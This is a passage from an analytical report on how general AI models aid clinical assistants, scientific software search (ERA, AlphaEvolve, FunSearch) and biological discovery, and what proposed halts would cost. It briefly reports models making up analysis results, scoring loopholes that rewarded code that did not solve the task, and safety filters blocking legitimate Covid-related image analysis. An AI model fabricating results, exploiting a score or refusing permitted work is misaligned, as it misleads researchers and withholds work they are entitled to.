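This study has a conflict of interest too. None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence, but the company emailed the surveys and paid the doctors. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted finished the survey. GPT-5.5 may have lost partly because doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and its answers were shorter in 83% of its comparisons.

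The two studies also took their real questions from different tools. Vishwanath and colleagues used questions that clinicians had put to a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and Feng and colleagues used questions from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of tool that had originally received the questions performed better. Doctors may well take different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician at a Boston hospital who also worked on the AMIE study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 14 points on questions that did not come from its users, which suggests that its advantage is real but smaller than the main result indicates.

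Neither study shows whether a good assistant needs a general model, because both compare finished products. OpenEvidence might do better because of better search, better sources or a better model. Only changing the model inside OpenEvidence and keeping the rest the same could separate the model's effect from the others. Comparisons of other products that add software around a general model have the same problem. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of one such product, cites an evaluation in which clinical agents were only modestly more accurate than the plain models but processed more than ten times as much text.

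It is also unclear how specialised OpenEvidence is. The company says it trains only on medical literature and coordinates a group of its own medical models. If it trained those models from scratch, OpenEvidence would be the best evidence yet that doctors can have a good assistant without general AI. But developers also say they have trained a model when they have adapted an existing one, so the company's description doesn't show whether it started from scratch.

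### Whether clinicians need the newest model

Exam scores no longer help much in answering this. The table combines results from different selections of MedQA questions, so small differences mean little.

| System | Year | Type | MedQA score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 2023 | Medically tuned | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 with special prompting | 2023 | General | 90.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 2025 | Small, open and medically tuned | 87.7% |
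| GPT-5 | 2025 | General | 96.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | General | 99.7% |
| OpenEvidence's Darwin | 2026 | Clinical product | 100% |

The last two figures come from TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. They differ by two answers on 660 questions. OpenEvidence cautions that such tests measure a model working alone, whereas doctors use these tools to support their own judgement.

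HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is closer to practice. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and doctors wrote the criteria for judging the model's reply to each one. Newer models score much higher on it than GPT-4o, the model that Penda used. GPT-4o scored 32%, while o3, a reasoning model released about a year later, scored 60% and GPT-5 scored 67%. A harder successor, HealthBench Professional, tests the kind of work that clinicians do, and Darwin scored 82.7% on it, according to Fierce Healthcare.

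The Penda results suggest how much a better model could add there. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases and ignored it in 23%. A perfect model could have improved few of these alerts, but persuading officers to act on the good ones could have changed many more visits. Korom and colleagues also conclude that the main obstacle is now putting models to use rather than their quality, though several of them work for OpenAI, which has an interest in saying that better models are needed.

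Alerts can't show what the model missed. In Korom and colleagues' study, reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 20% of visits where AI Consult's final rating of the diagnosis was green. The corresponding figure for treatment was 34%. Some of these errors will be disagreements between doctors, but a stronger model would probably catch others. Penda could already use one, because newer models answer quickly at a low price.

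Small open models may be good enough for some of this work. Google's MedGemma, a family of open-weight medical models, shows that medical training can help. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 87.7% on MedQA, compared with about 75% for Gemma 3, the general model it was built from. That is a much better result than Jeong and colleagues found for earlier medical models. A hospital can run MedGemma on its own machines, so patient data can stay on site. However, Google trained Gemma 3 partly to imitate a larger general model, so MedGemma owes part of its ability to both.

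General models can also be small and open. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 58% on HealthBench, almost as high as o3 and far higher than GPT-4o. It runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Penda could therefore use a stronger model than the one in its trials without relying on a frontier company from day to day.

None of these scores shows that patients would be healthier. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* also cites a review of 83 studies that found no detectable difference between generative AI and doctors overall, although AI did worse than expert doctors. About three quarters of those studies had a high risk of bias. The Penda trial is one of the few that measured what happened to patients, and its model, GPT-4o, scored 32% on HealthBench. Nobody has run a similar trial with a model that scores twice as high, so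 stronger models could still help patients in a way that GPT-4o did not.

### Clinical assistants under the three halts

A halt on larger general models would leave all of these assistants in use. AI Consult ran on a model from 2024 and AMIE on one from 2025. Developers could still improve search, prompts and the timing of alerts, which at Penda mattered more than the model. They could also keep improving models of today's size. For example, o3 owes much of its advantage over GPT-4o to training that taught it to reason before answering. Patients with rare or complicated conditions would probably lose most, because doctors turn to the strongest models for those cases.

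A cap on all large training runs would have much the same effect. Google trained Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter version on 14 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule took

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is almost exactly as much as Evo 2 took, so developers could keep making models like MedGemma under a limit far below Aguirre's.

Withdrawing existing general models would do far more damage here than in any of the earlier cases. AI Consult and AMIE would stop working, as would note-taking software that drafts with a general model. Penda could go back to its decision trees, which would preserve good care for the conditions they cover. The trial evidence suggests that its officers would then keep worse notes and their records would show more errors, but the effect on patients over the next two weeks would be small and uncertain. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that "we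 probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this."

In the United States, the effect would depend largely on how the law classified OpenEvidence. Its role in hospitals is growing. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in December 2026 it began offering to connect its assistant to hospitals' record systems for free. Over a million clinicians could keep using the assistant if the law treated it as specialised, but would otherwise have to go back to searching the literature themselves.

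Exempting medically tuned models from rules on general-purpose models might not protect medicine, because they can be built on general language models, as MedGemma is. A developer could instead train a new model on medical text alone, but it would need much of the broad training that makes a model general, because it would have to understand hurried notes about any complaint, in everyday language and perhaps several languages.

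## Writing scientific software with general models

AI Consult needs a language model for every patient visit, but a scientific program written by a general model can run without the model. Scientists use such programs to clean up measurements, simulate molecules and forecast epidemics, and writing them by hand is slow. This research depends on general models to the extent that they write the programs better or faster than people do.

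### How Google's system searches for a better program

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system for "scorable tasks", where a computer can grade any proposed solution with a number. A scientist provides a description of the problem, some data, and code that calculates the score. A general language model writes a program, and ERA runs it in isolation and scores it. ERA then selects one of the programs written so far, gives the model its code and score, and asks for a better version. It repeats this hundreds of times and returns the program with the best score.

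If ERA always worked on the current leader, it would abandon ideas that start badly but have more potential. It therefore gives each program u a priority,

priority(u) = rank(u) + (1 / n) × √N / (1 + V(u)),

and works next on the program with the highest one. Here rank(u) is larger for programs with better scores, and n is the number of programs so far. V(u) counts how often ERA has tried u or a program descended from it, and N is the sum of those counts over all programs. The second term shrinks each time ERA returns to the same program, so neglected ones get a turn. Scores usually stop rising after 300 to 1,000 programs.

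Scientists can also add research ideas, such as a summary of a published method, to the model's instructions. In some runs, the developers had a model compare two methods and then told ERA to combine the best parts of both.

### Single-cell data and COVID-19 forecasts

Biologists can now measure gene activity in millions of individual cells, but measurements from different laboratories differ for technical reasons. Nearly 300 tools exist to remove these differences, called batch effects, while preserving biological ones. Aygün and colleagues ran ERA on a separate dataset and tested the resulting programs on a public benchmark with 1.7 million cells and 13 measures of quality.

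ERA's best program scored 14% higher than the best published method, ComBat. The program started from BBKNN, which links each cell to similar cells in every batch. On its 429th attempt, ERA added a step that first applies ComBat's correction to the data. Both methods were years old, and the gain came largely from combining them. Of the 87 methods that ERA implemented, 40 outperformed everything on the leaderboard. Ideas from the literature worked better than those from Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses. Only one of the co-scientist's 12 attempts was among the 40.

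On the same benchmark, only one of six specialised methods based on foundation models for cells did better than a control that made no correction. A general model writing fairly conventional statistical software was more useful here than large networks trained on cell data.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combines forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions from dozens of expert teams. ERA produced a forecasting model for each period of the 2024–25 season, using the previous six weeks to choose between candidates. Its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's combined forecast. However, the test was retrospective. ERA used the admissions data as they stood on May 1, 2025, while the expert teams had only what hospitals had reported at the time, so later corrections to the data may explain some of ERA's lead. Fourteen of ERA's other forecasting methods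 also did better than the combined forecast, but that comparison covered only three weeks.

*Nature* published the work in May 2026. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that selected outside testers could use a prototype built with ERA. By then, Google Research (2026) was also using ERA in cosmology, atmospheric monitoring and neuroscience.

The method depends on having an accurate score. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) found that several scoring programs from earlier research gave high scores to code that didn't solve the problem. Their own system's score on a signal-processing task fell from 0.93 to 0.79 after they closed a loophole in the scoring. Writing a good score can also take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians using a similar Google system, reports that experts spent many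 months working out what to ask for. Much of medicine, such as judging whether a treatment plan suits a patient, has no score that a computer can calculate in minutes.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

ERA builds on two earlier systems from Google DeepMind. One of them, FunSearch, repeatedly rewrote a single short function. Google DeepMind (2023) presented it as the first use of language models to make discoveries on open mathematical problems. One of its problems concerned cap sets, which are sets of points, no three of them on a line, in a many-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before. It also found a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), the rule used 0.44%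 excess bins on large test problems, while the better of two standard rules used 3.9%.

AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, can rewrite whole files of code in any programming language. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it for about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best comparable method since 1969 had needed 49.

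DeepMind had built a specialised system, AlphaTensor, to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. Matej Balog, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, told VentureBeat that the team was surprised when AlphaEvolve, a more general system, did better (*Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*). A specialised system can solve a well-defined problem, as AlphaFold did, but a more general system may later do better, as happened with AlphaTensor.

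### What happens when researchers swap the language model

Researchers can measure what a stronger general model adds to these systems by replacing the model and leaving the search and scoring unchanged.

FunSearch's developers compared three ways of rewriting code on one hard problem related to cap sets. With Codey, Google's coding model, FunSearch found the complete solution in two of five runs. With StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, it never found the complete solution but still improved on the best result known before FunSearch. Random changes to the code, with no language model, did much worse even after 50 million programs. So FunSearch needed a language model, but a small one was enough to produce a new mathematical result. Novikov and colleagues write that FunSearch gained nothing from larger models.

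They report the opposite for AlphaEvolve, which normally uses a mixture of a fast model and a stronger one. With only a small model, it did significantly worse at finding ways to multiply matrices. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compared an expensive model with one that cost about a thirtieth as much per word of output. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many attempts but still improved on the published result most cheaply, for a few dollars. On a harder problem, about objects called Nikodym sets, it could not find the most elaborate constructions. Using only the strongest model sometimes worked worse than mixing in a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions were more varied.

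In the most useful comparison for biology and medicine, Aygün and colleagues ran ERA with five models on the cell-data problem and an influenza forecasting problem. The table compares ERA's search with taking the best of many independent attempts by the same model. Higher scores are better for cell data, and lower errors are better for forecasts.

| Model | Cell data: independent attempts | Cell data: ERA | Flu error: independent attempts | Flu error: ERA |
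| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

How much a better model helps ERA depends on the problem. For cell data, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, with the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro raised ERA's score by only 0.009. Repeated runs with the same model typically differ by about 0.01, so the gain could be chance, although small differences on this measure can matter. For flu, the stronger model cut the error by 22%, far more than the usual variation between runs.

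The search can also make up for a weaker model. Gemini 2.5 Flash with ERA did about as well on flu as Gemini 3.1 Pro without it, and better on cell data. All of ERA's main results, including the 40 methods for cell data and the COVID-19 forecasts, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and found a modest improvement.

More recent comparisons suggest the same conclusion. Farahbakhsh and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, to write programs that remove noise from single-cell data. On three datasets, these programs had 3% to 5% lower error than an earlier system that fine-tuned the 2025 open model gpt-oss-120b on each problem. But a rival search system, also running on GPT-6 Sol, did slightly worse than the fine-tuned open model. Each result comes from a single run, so differences this small are uncertain. In *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm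 Design on Complex Systems* (2026), three versions of GPT-5.6 achieved similar results when designing algorithms for networks such as power grids.

Models differ more when they have no score to guide them. *BIABench* (2026) tested AI agents on analysing microscope images and ran one of them with different models. The agent averaged 0.65 with GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.63 with Claude Opus 5 and 0.52 with the open-weight Kimi K2.6. *BIABench* also compared three agents designed for biology with three general coding agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no overall advantage for the biology agents.

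### How scientists code with AI

Few scientists have a system like ERA. Most who write code with AI use a chatbot or a coding agent, and estimates of how many do so vary widely.

| Source | Who | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey at one large institute, 2025 | Researchers | 43.2% used AI to help write code |
| Anthropic, February and March 2026 | 1,260 social scientists | 81% had tried chatbots in research; 20% used coding agents |
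| Public code on GitHub, to February 2026 | 15,933 publishing scientists | 2.1% had submitted code written with Claude Code |
| *Nature* poll, June 2026 | Researchers | 25% used AI daily; 34% never did |

The first figure appears in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), the second in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), and the third in *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, a summary of a study by Yang. The 2.1% is a minimum because it covers only code that scientists made public with one product's label attached. The Nature poll covered AI of any kind, and its respondents tended to prefer models designed for specific scientific tasks to general chatbots. In a survey of 3,200 researchers by the publisher Elsevier, described in Cursor's *Elsevier reports*, 58% used AI in 2025, up from 34% a year earlier, but mostly to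 find and summarise papers.

The time this saves is harder to estimate. Anthropic found that social scientists who use coding agents post more working papers, but more productive researchers may be quicker to adopt them. Men and researchers at top universities are also more likely to use the agents, so users and non-users differ in other ways. The clearest measurements come from automated searches. An ERA run on cell data tested 500 programs in about seven hours, and AlphaEvolve reduced one optimisation job at Google from months of engineering to days. Both figures come from the developers and concern problems that already had a way to score solutions, so they probably overstate the gain for a typical laboratory.

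Ordinary analysis also leaves more room for mistakes. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested 12 models on 97 analyses based on published biological studies, broken into 662 steps. The models' average scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.57 out of 1. Scores fell after the first step and were lower on steps that relied on the models' own earlier answers. The most common mistake was returning far too many or far too few results, for example by applying a different statistical filter from the one requested. Some models made up results, Grok 4.3 most often. A biologist could easily miss errors like these because the code runs and the output looks reasonable.

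Telling the models which answers were wrong and letting them try again raised every average score by 0.09 to 0.13, nearly as much as the difference between the best and worst models. A laboratory that checks each step of an analysis could therefore gain about as much as one that switches from the weakest of these models to the strongest. Price was a poor guide to quality, as Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 12 times as much as MiniMax-M3 and scored only 0.01 higher. The reference answers came from published papers, which can contain mistakes, and the test predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do considerably better.

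### Whether general models now help build specialised ones

DeepMind finished AlphaFold 2 before general coding tools were available, but developers of newer specialised models may well use them.

The best first-hand evidence comes from users of AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), which reviews the system's first year, reports that the system improved DeepConsensus, a specialised model that corrects DNA sequencing errors. The new version made 30% fewer errors in detecting gene variants. Aaron Wenger of PacBio, which makes sequencing machines, said the solution "unlocks meaningfully higher accuracy rates" for its instruments. Schrödinger, which makes drug discovery software, used AlphaEvolve to make its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster to train and run. Gabriel Marques, who leads its machine-learning work, said companies could now screen candidate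 molecules in days instead of months.

These statements show that general models already improve specialised ones in ways that matter to customers, but not that the specialised models depend on general ones. DeepConsensus and Schrödinger's models existed before AlphaEvolve improved them, and would have kept working without it. The statements also appear in an announcement from a company that sells access to AlphaEvolve and had no reason to include disappointing results.

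Neither example is a protein predictor, but one of Farahbakhsh and colleagues' tasks was to speed up TriMul, the operation that AlphaFold-style networks use to keep the positions of three amino acids consistent. Their agent, running on GPT-6 Sol, wrote a version that took 2,080 microseconds, compared with 2,198 for the fine-tuned open model's version. A faster TriMul makes protein models cheaper to train and run, but a 5% improvement isn't essential.

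Everyday coding help is probably more common than such searches and harder to detect. Farahbakhsh and colleagues disclose that they used Claude Code and ChatGPT to write and debug parts of their software, and read and tested all of it themselves. If developers of biological models work the same way, they depend on general AI for speed but could still write their software without it.

### The overlap with automating AI research

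AI research consists largely of writing code, running it and comparing scores, and ERA does the same for biology. Aygün and colleagues developed ERA on Kaggle machine-learning competitions before applying it to cells and epidemics. Many campaigners have a particular reason to restrict models that are good at AI research, because they fear that AI will soon speed up its own development. Such restrictions could also affect scientific tools like ERA.

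AlphaEvolve (2025) has already done both kinds of work. Besides its results in mathematics, it sped up an operation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini was helping to speed up its own training. Google DeepMind now also uses AlphaEvolve regularly to design its next generation of AI chips. Other researchers have automated more of the research process. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) uses a similar search over programs to test ideas in machine learning, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes how language models can carry a project from the first idea to a written paper.

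A government could try to restrict the uses of a model's coding skill rather than the skill itself, for example by requiring AI companies to refuse requests for help with training large language models. Some requests would be easy to recognise, but others would be hard, because code that makes a transformer train faster may be equally useful for a protein model and a chatbot, and a user can describe the task without saying what it is for. Filters also block legitimate work. In *BIABench*, the AI companies' safety filters stopped two general coding agents from analysing microscope images of cells because the task involved the virus that causes Covid-19.

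Allowing only models trained on code would not solve the problem either. Such models could preserve some of the scientific benefit, since FunSearch's models learned from code alone. But they could not read papers and turn the methods into programs, which produced ERA's best results. They would also still be able to write code, which is the skill that worries campaigners.

### What scientists would lose under each halt

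A halt on larger general models would leave scientists with tools at least as good as those behind the results above. ERA outperformed the published methods with a cheap model from 2025, so researchers could apply it to many more problems without further scaling. They could also write better scores and check more of each analysis. They would miss out on gains in harder problems, such as the flu forecasts, where stronger models made a clear difference, and in long analyses that no automatic score can guide. The same coding models that remained useful to science would also continue to make AI training more efficient, which is a problem for the campaigners.

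A cap on all large training runs would have about the same effect, because the programs these systems write need little computation. If regulators lowered the cap because algorithms had improved, as Aguirre expects, the coding models would be part of the reason.

Withdrawing general models would do more damage, but finished software, such as ERA's method for cell data and the improved DeepConsensus, would still work. Software that needs regular rewriting would be affected sooner. For instance, ERA chose a new COVID-19 model for each period, so without it forecasters would have to update the last model by hand. Scientists would go back to writing programs more slowly and trying fewer ideas.

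Open-weight models could replace much of what was lost, if the law allowed people to use them. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve that gets good results for its cost with open-weight models. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, the best open-weight coding model of mid-2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a standard test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 solved 62.1% of the problems and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. The gap was much larger in the study's own trials, which counted defects in finished work, though the researchers had compressed GLM-5.2 to run it on their own machines. Scientists who relied on such a model would have to spend more time finding its mistakes.

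## Choosing hypotheses and experiments in biology

ERA can try hundreds of programs because a computer scores each one within minutes. In biology, testing an idea often requires a laboratory experiment that takes weeks, so researchers can test only a few ideas and have to choose them well. Several groups now let general models make some of these choices. Amodei's "virtual biologist" would do this kind of work, so the groups' results are directly relevant to his disagreement with the campaigners.

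### The Virtual Lab's nanobodies

Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and some of them bind to the virus that causes Covid-19. As the virus mutates, older nanobodies stop binding. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) assigned a team of AI agents to adapt nanobodies to newer variants. Each agent was a language model instructed to play a role. A "principal investigator" set the agenda and drew conclusions, specialists such as an immunologist and a machine-learning expert contributed ideas, and a critic looked for mistakes.

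The agents built a pipeline from three existing tools and used it to modify four known nanobodies. ESM, the protein language model, evaluated possible mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for proteins that bind to each other, predicted how each mutated nanobody would fit the virus. Rosetta, an older modelling program, refined the predicted structures. The pipeline ranked the candidates by a weighted score, and 92 went to the laboratory.

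| Step | Who or what did it |
| --- | --- |
| Setting the problem | People |
| Choosing the tools and combining them into a pipeline | General model |
| Evaluating mutations | ESM |
| Predicting how nanobody and virus fit together | AlphaFold-Multimer |
| Refining the structures | Rosetta |
| Making and testing the designs | People |

Stanford University (2025) reports that the agents needed only a few days. In Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*, John Pak, whose laboratory tested the designs, calls the agents' pipeline "quite creative" but also "very reasonable".

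Two designs stood out. A version of the nanobody Nb21 with four changed amino acids gained the ability to bind to the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and a version of Ty1, also with four changes, gained binding to JN.1. Pak's laboratory validated the designs, and a nanobody that binds to a virus in a test may still fail to protect a patient. The commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* therefore goes too far in concluding that such agents can autonomously generate and validate therapeutic molecules.

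People could have done the study without agents. An experienced protein designer would probably have thought of the same three tools. Swanson and colleagues used agents because many scientists can't easily get help from experts in other fields. A general model that can identify the available tools and connect them may be very useful to a virologist who has no protein designer nearby.

Specialised design programs have also improved. *Nanobodies in biomedicine*, a 2026 review, lists eight that researchers have used to design nanobodies from scratch, with relatively high success. One of them, Germinal, succeeds up to 22% of the time, according to Collison in *Arc Discoveries*. Two of the Virtual Lab's 92 designs, about 2%, stood out. These figures aren't comparable, because the tasks and the standards for success differ, but they show that designing good nanobodies doesn't require a team of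 agents.

### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, which runs on Gemini, takes a research goal written in ordinary language and returns a ranked list of hypotheses with experiments to test them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how several Gemini agents divide the work. The generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by staging debates. The reflection agent criticises them and searches the web for evidence against them. The ranking agent compares them in a tournament, and the evolution agent rewrites the better ones for the next round.

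The tournament uses Elo ratings, which also rank chess players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the standard formula for the chance that A wins a comparison is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400)),

so a 200-point lead means a 76% chance. The winner of each comparison gains points from the loser, and gains more if the result was unexpected.

Across 203 research goals, the co-scientist's Elo ratings rose steadily as it ran for longer. But an AI model judges the comparisons behind these ratings, so they could rise without the science getting better. For 11 goals, experts separately ranked the co-scientist's answers against those of three general models. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), but random ranking would give 2.5, so its lead was small. On the Elo ratings, newer reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 were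 competitive with the co-scientist while using much less computation. A better general model may therefore replace some of the system built around it.

The developers then tested some of the co-scientist's proposals in the laboratory, starting with acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The system searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs, oncologists chose five from its top 30 suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug that had already been tried in a phase 2 leukaemia trial, where it did little for heavily pretreated patients. The co-scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients. But in a later analysis, the system recommended the drug for frail, heavily pretreated patients, who seem similar to those in the trial.

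Next, the team asked for drugs with no earlier evidence in this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked. The table gives the concentration that inhibited each cell type by half, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | Type | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Not leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
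| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

KIRA6 is at best a lead for one kind of leukaemia. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in its toxicity to KG-1a leukaemia cells and TK6 comparison cells, but it was more toxic to TK6 than to two of the four leukaemia types.

The co-scientist also proposed three new targets for treating liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown in the lab. One of those drugs, vorinostat, is already sold as a cancer treatment.

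The best-known test compared the co-scientist's answer with an unpublished finding. Researchers at Imperial College London had worked out how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which sometimes carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. They gave the co-scientist a little background and asked it to explain the spread. Within two days, its top hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses tails from a variety of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

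How much of this was already in the literature is disputed. In 2023 the same group had published evidence that these pieces of DNA spread by taking phage tails. The co-scientist still had to infer that the tails could come from phages of different species, but that is a much smaller step than discovering the whole mechanism. Earlier laboratory studies had also linked drugs in vorinostat's class to reduced scarring. Others had already explored KIRA6's target in leukaemia, according to the co-scientist's own output, which rated the idea as only moderately new.

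Connecting facts scattered across the literature is still useful, and people often fail to do it. The Imperial test probably makes the system look better than it is, because the researchers knew their question had a good answer. A scientist who doesn't know the answer may ask a worse question, and then has to decide which of many plausible hypotheses is worth months of work. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a testable hypothesis for a broader discovery. Gottweis and colleagues describe their leukaemia experiments as a first check that cannot replace animal and clinical studies.

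### Two specialised models with general ancestors

The Virtual Lab and the co-scientist use general models as they are. Other developers fine-tune a general model on biological data to make a specialised system, and it is unknown how much of that system's ability comes from training on general text.

Google and Yale University made C2S-Scale this way from Gemma, the general model behind MedGemma. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) introduced the 27-billion-parameter version. The method turns a cell into a "sentence" by listing the names of its genes from most to least active, so a language model can read it.

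The team used the model to look for a cancer drug. The immune system recognises a tumour cell partly by protein fragments the cell displays on its surface, and many tumours display too few. Interferon, a signalling protein, increases the display. The researchers wanted a drug that would strengthen a weak interferon signal but do nothing without one, so they had the model predict the effects of drugs with and without that signal. It picked out silmitasertib, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new Gemma model helped discover a new cancer treatment pathway* reports. An experiment then confirmed the prediction, though only in human cells. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on the display, but with a low dose of interferon it increased the display by about 50%, according to Google's announcement.

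Google's smaller models could not find this effect, according to *Google’s Gemma AI model helps discover new potential cancer therapy pathway* (2025), AI Singapore's repost of the announcement. This is evidence that larger models help, but it doesn't show whether general pretraining does. Testing that would require training a network of the same size on the same cell data without starting from Gemma.

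*Accelerating life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2025) describes GPT-4b micro, a protein-design model that OpenAI built with Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing. The developers started from a scaled-down GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences, with some biological text and structures. Many of the sequences came with descriptions, related proteins or proteins known to interact with them, so scientists could prompt the model with similar information to specify what they wanted.

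Retro used it to redesign two of the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn an adult cell into a stem cell. The natural versions convert fewer than 0.1% of cells. In tests on human skin and connective-tissue cells, more than 30% of the model's versions of SOX2 outperformed the natural one, although they differed from it by more than 100 of its 317 amino acids on average. In conventional screens, which change only a few amino acids, fewer than 10% of variants typically succeed. For KLF4, the other redesigned factor, nearly half of the new versions improved on the best mixtures from the SOX2 experiment.

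Cells given the best redesigned proteins showed over 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as cells given the natural ones. In a separate experiment with cells from three donors over 50 years old, more than 30% of the cells began to show key markers within a week. The treated cells also had less DNA damage after exposure to a toxic drug. OpenAI reports that Retro replicated the main finding with other cell types and delivery methods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has invested in Retro, so outside replication would be stronger evidence.

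The high success rate is impressive for such large changes, but OpenAI compared the model with conventional screening, not with a specialised protein model such as ESM3. It also reports no results for a version trained without starting from GPT-4o. Starting from GPT-4o plausibly made the model better at following written descriptions, but the model might have learned enough from biological text alone. OpenAI calls the project an illustration of how quickly "a domain-specific model" can solve a focused problem, which is close to what the campaigners say.

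### The Claude enzyme search

Biologists have found some of their best tools by noticing something odd in nature. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, was first noticed as a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search for similar oddities. The company announced in September 2026 that its agents had made a discovery with little help.

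The agents looked for unusual DNA near the genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reports that one agent noticed a row of repeats without using a program designed to find them. The enzyme was already known, but Anthropic says nobody had catalogued the repeats beside its gene.

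Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares Anthropic's announcement with the company's technical report. The search took 949 agent sessions and 21.5 hours, without human intervention. In the next phase, scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. People also did all the laboratory work. The announcement describes the scientists' role as only the first prompt and the laboratory work, and omits that they directed the analysis.

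Nobody knows what the system does for the phages that carry it, and Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". The word "discovery" annoyed other biologists. One argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does (Newsroom America, *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, 2026, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review).

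Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes since 2022, when he first came across them in unusually large phages. He said they had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published them. The team also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those conversations. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them.

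Mestre considers the two results "essentially the same finding", according to an October CNN story, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that its scientists had guided the search more than they suggested. No public evidence settles the matter.

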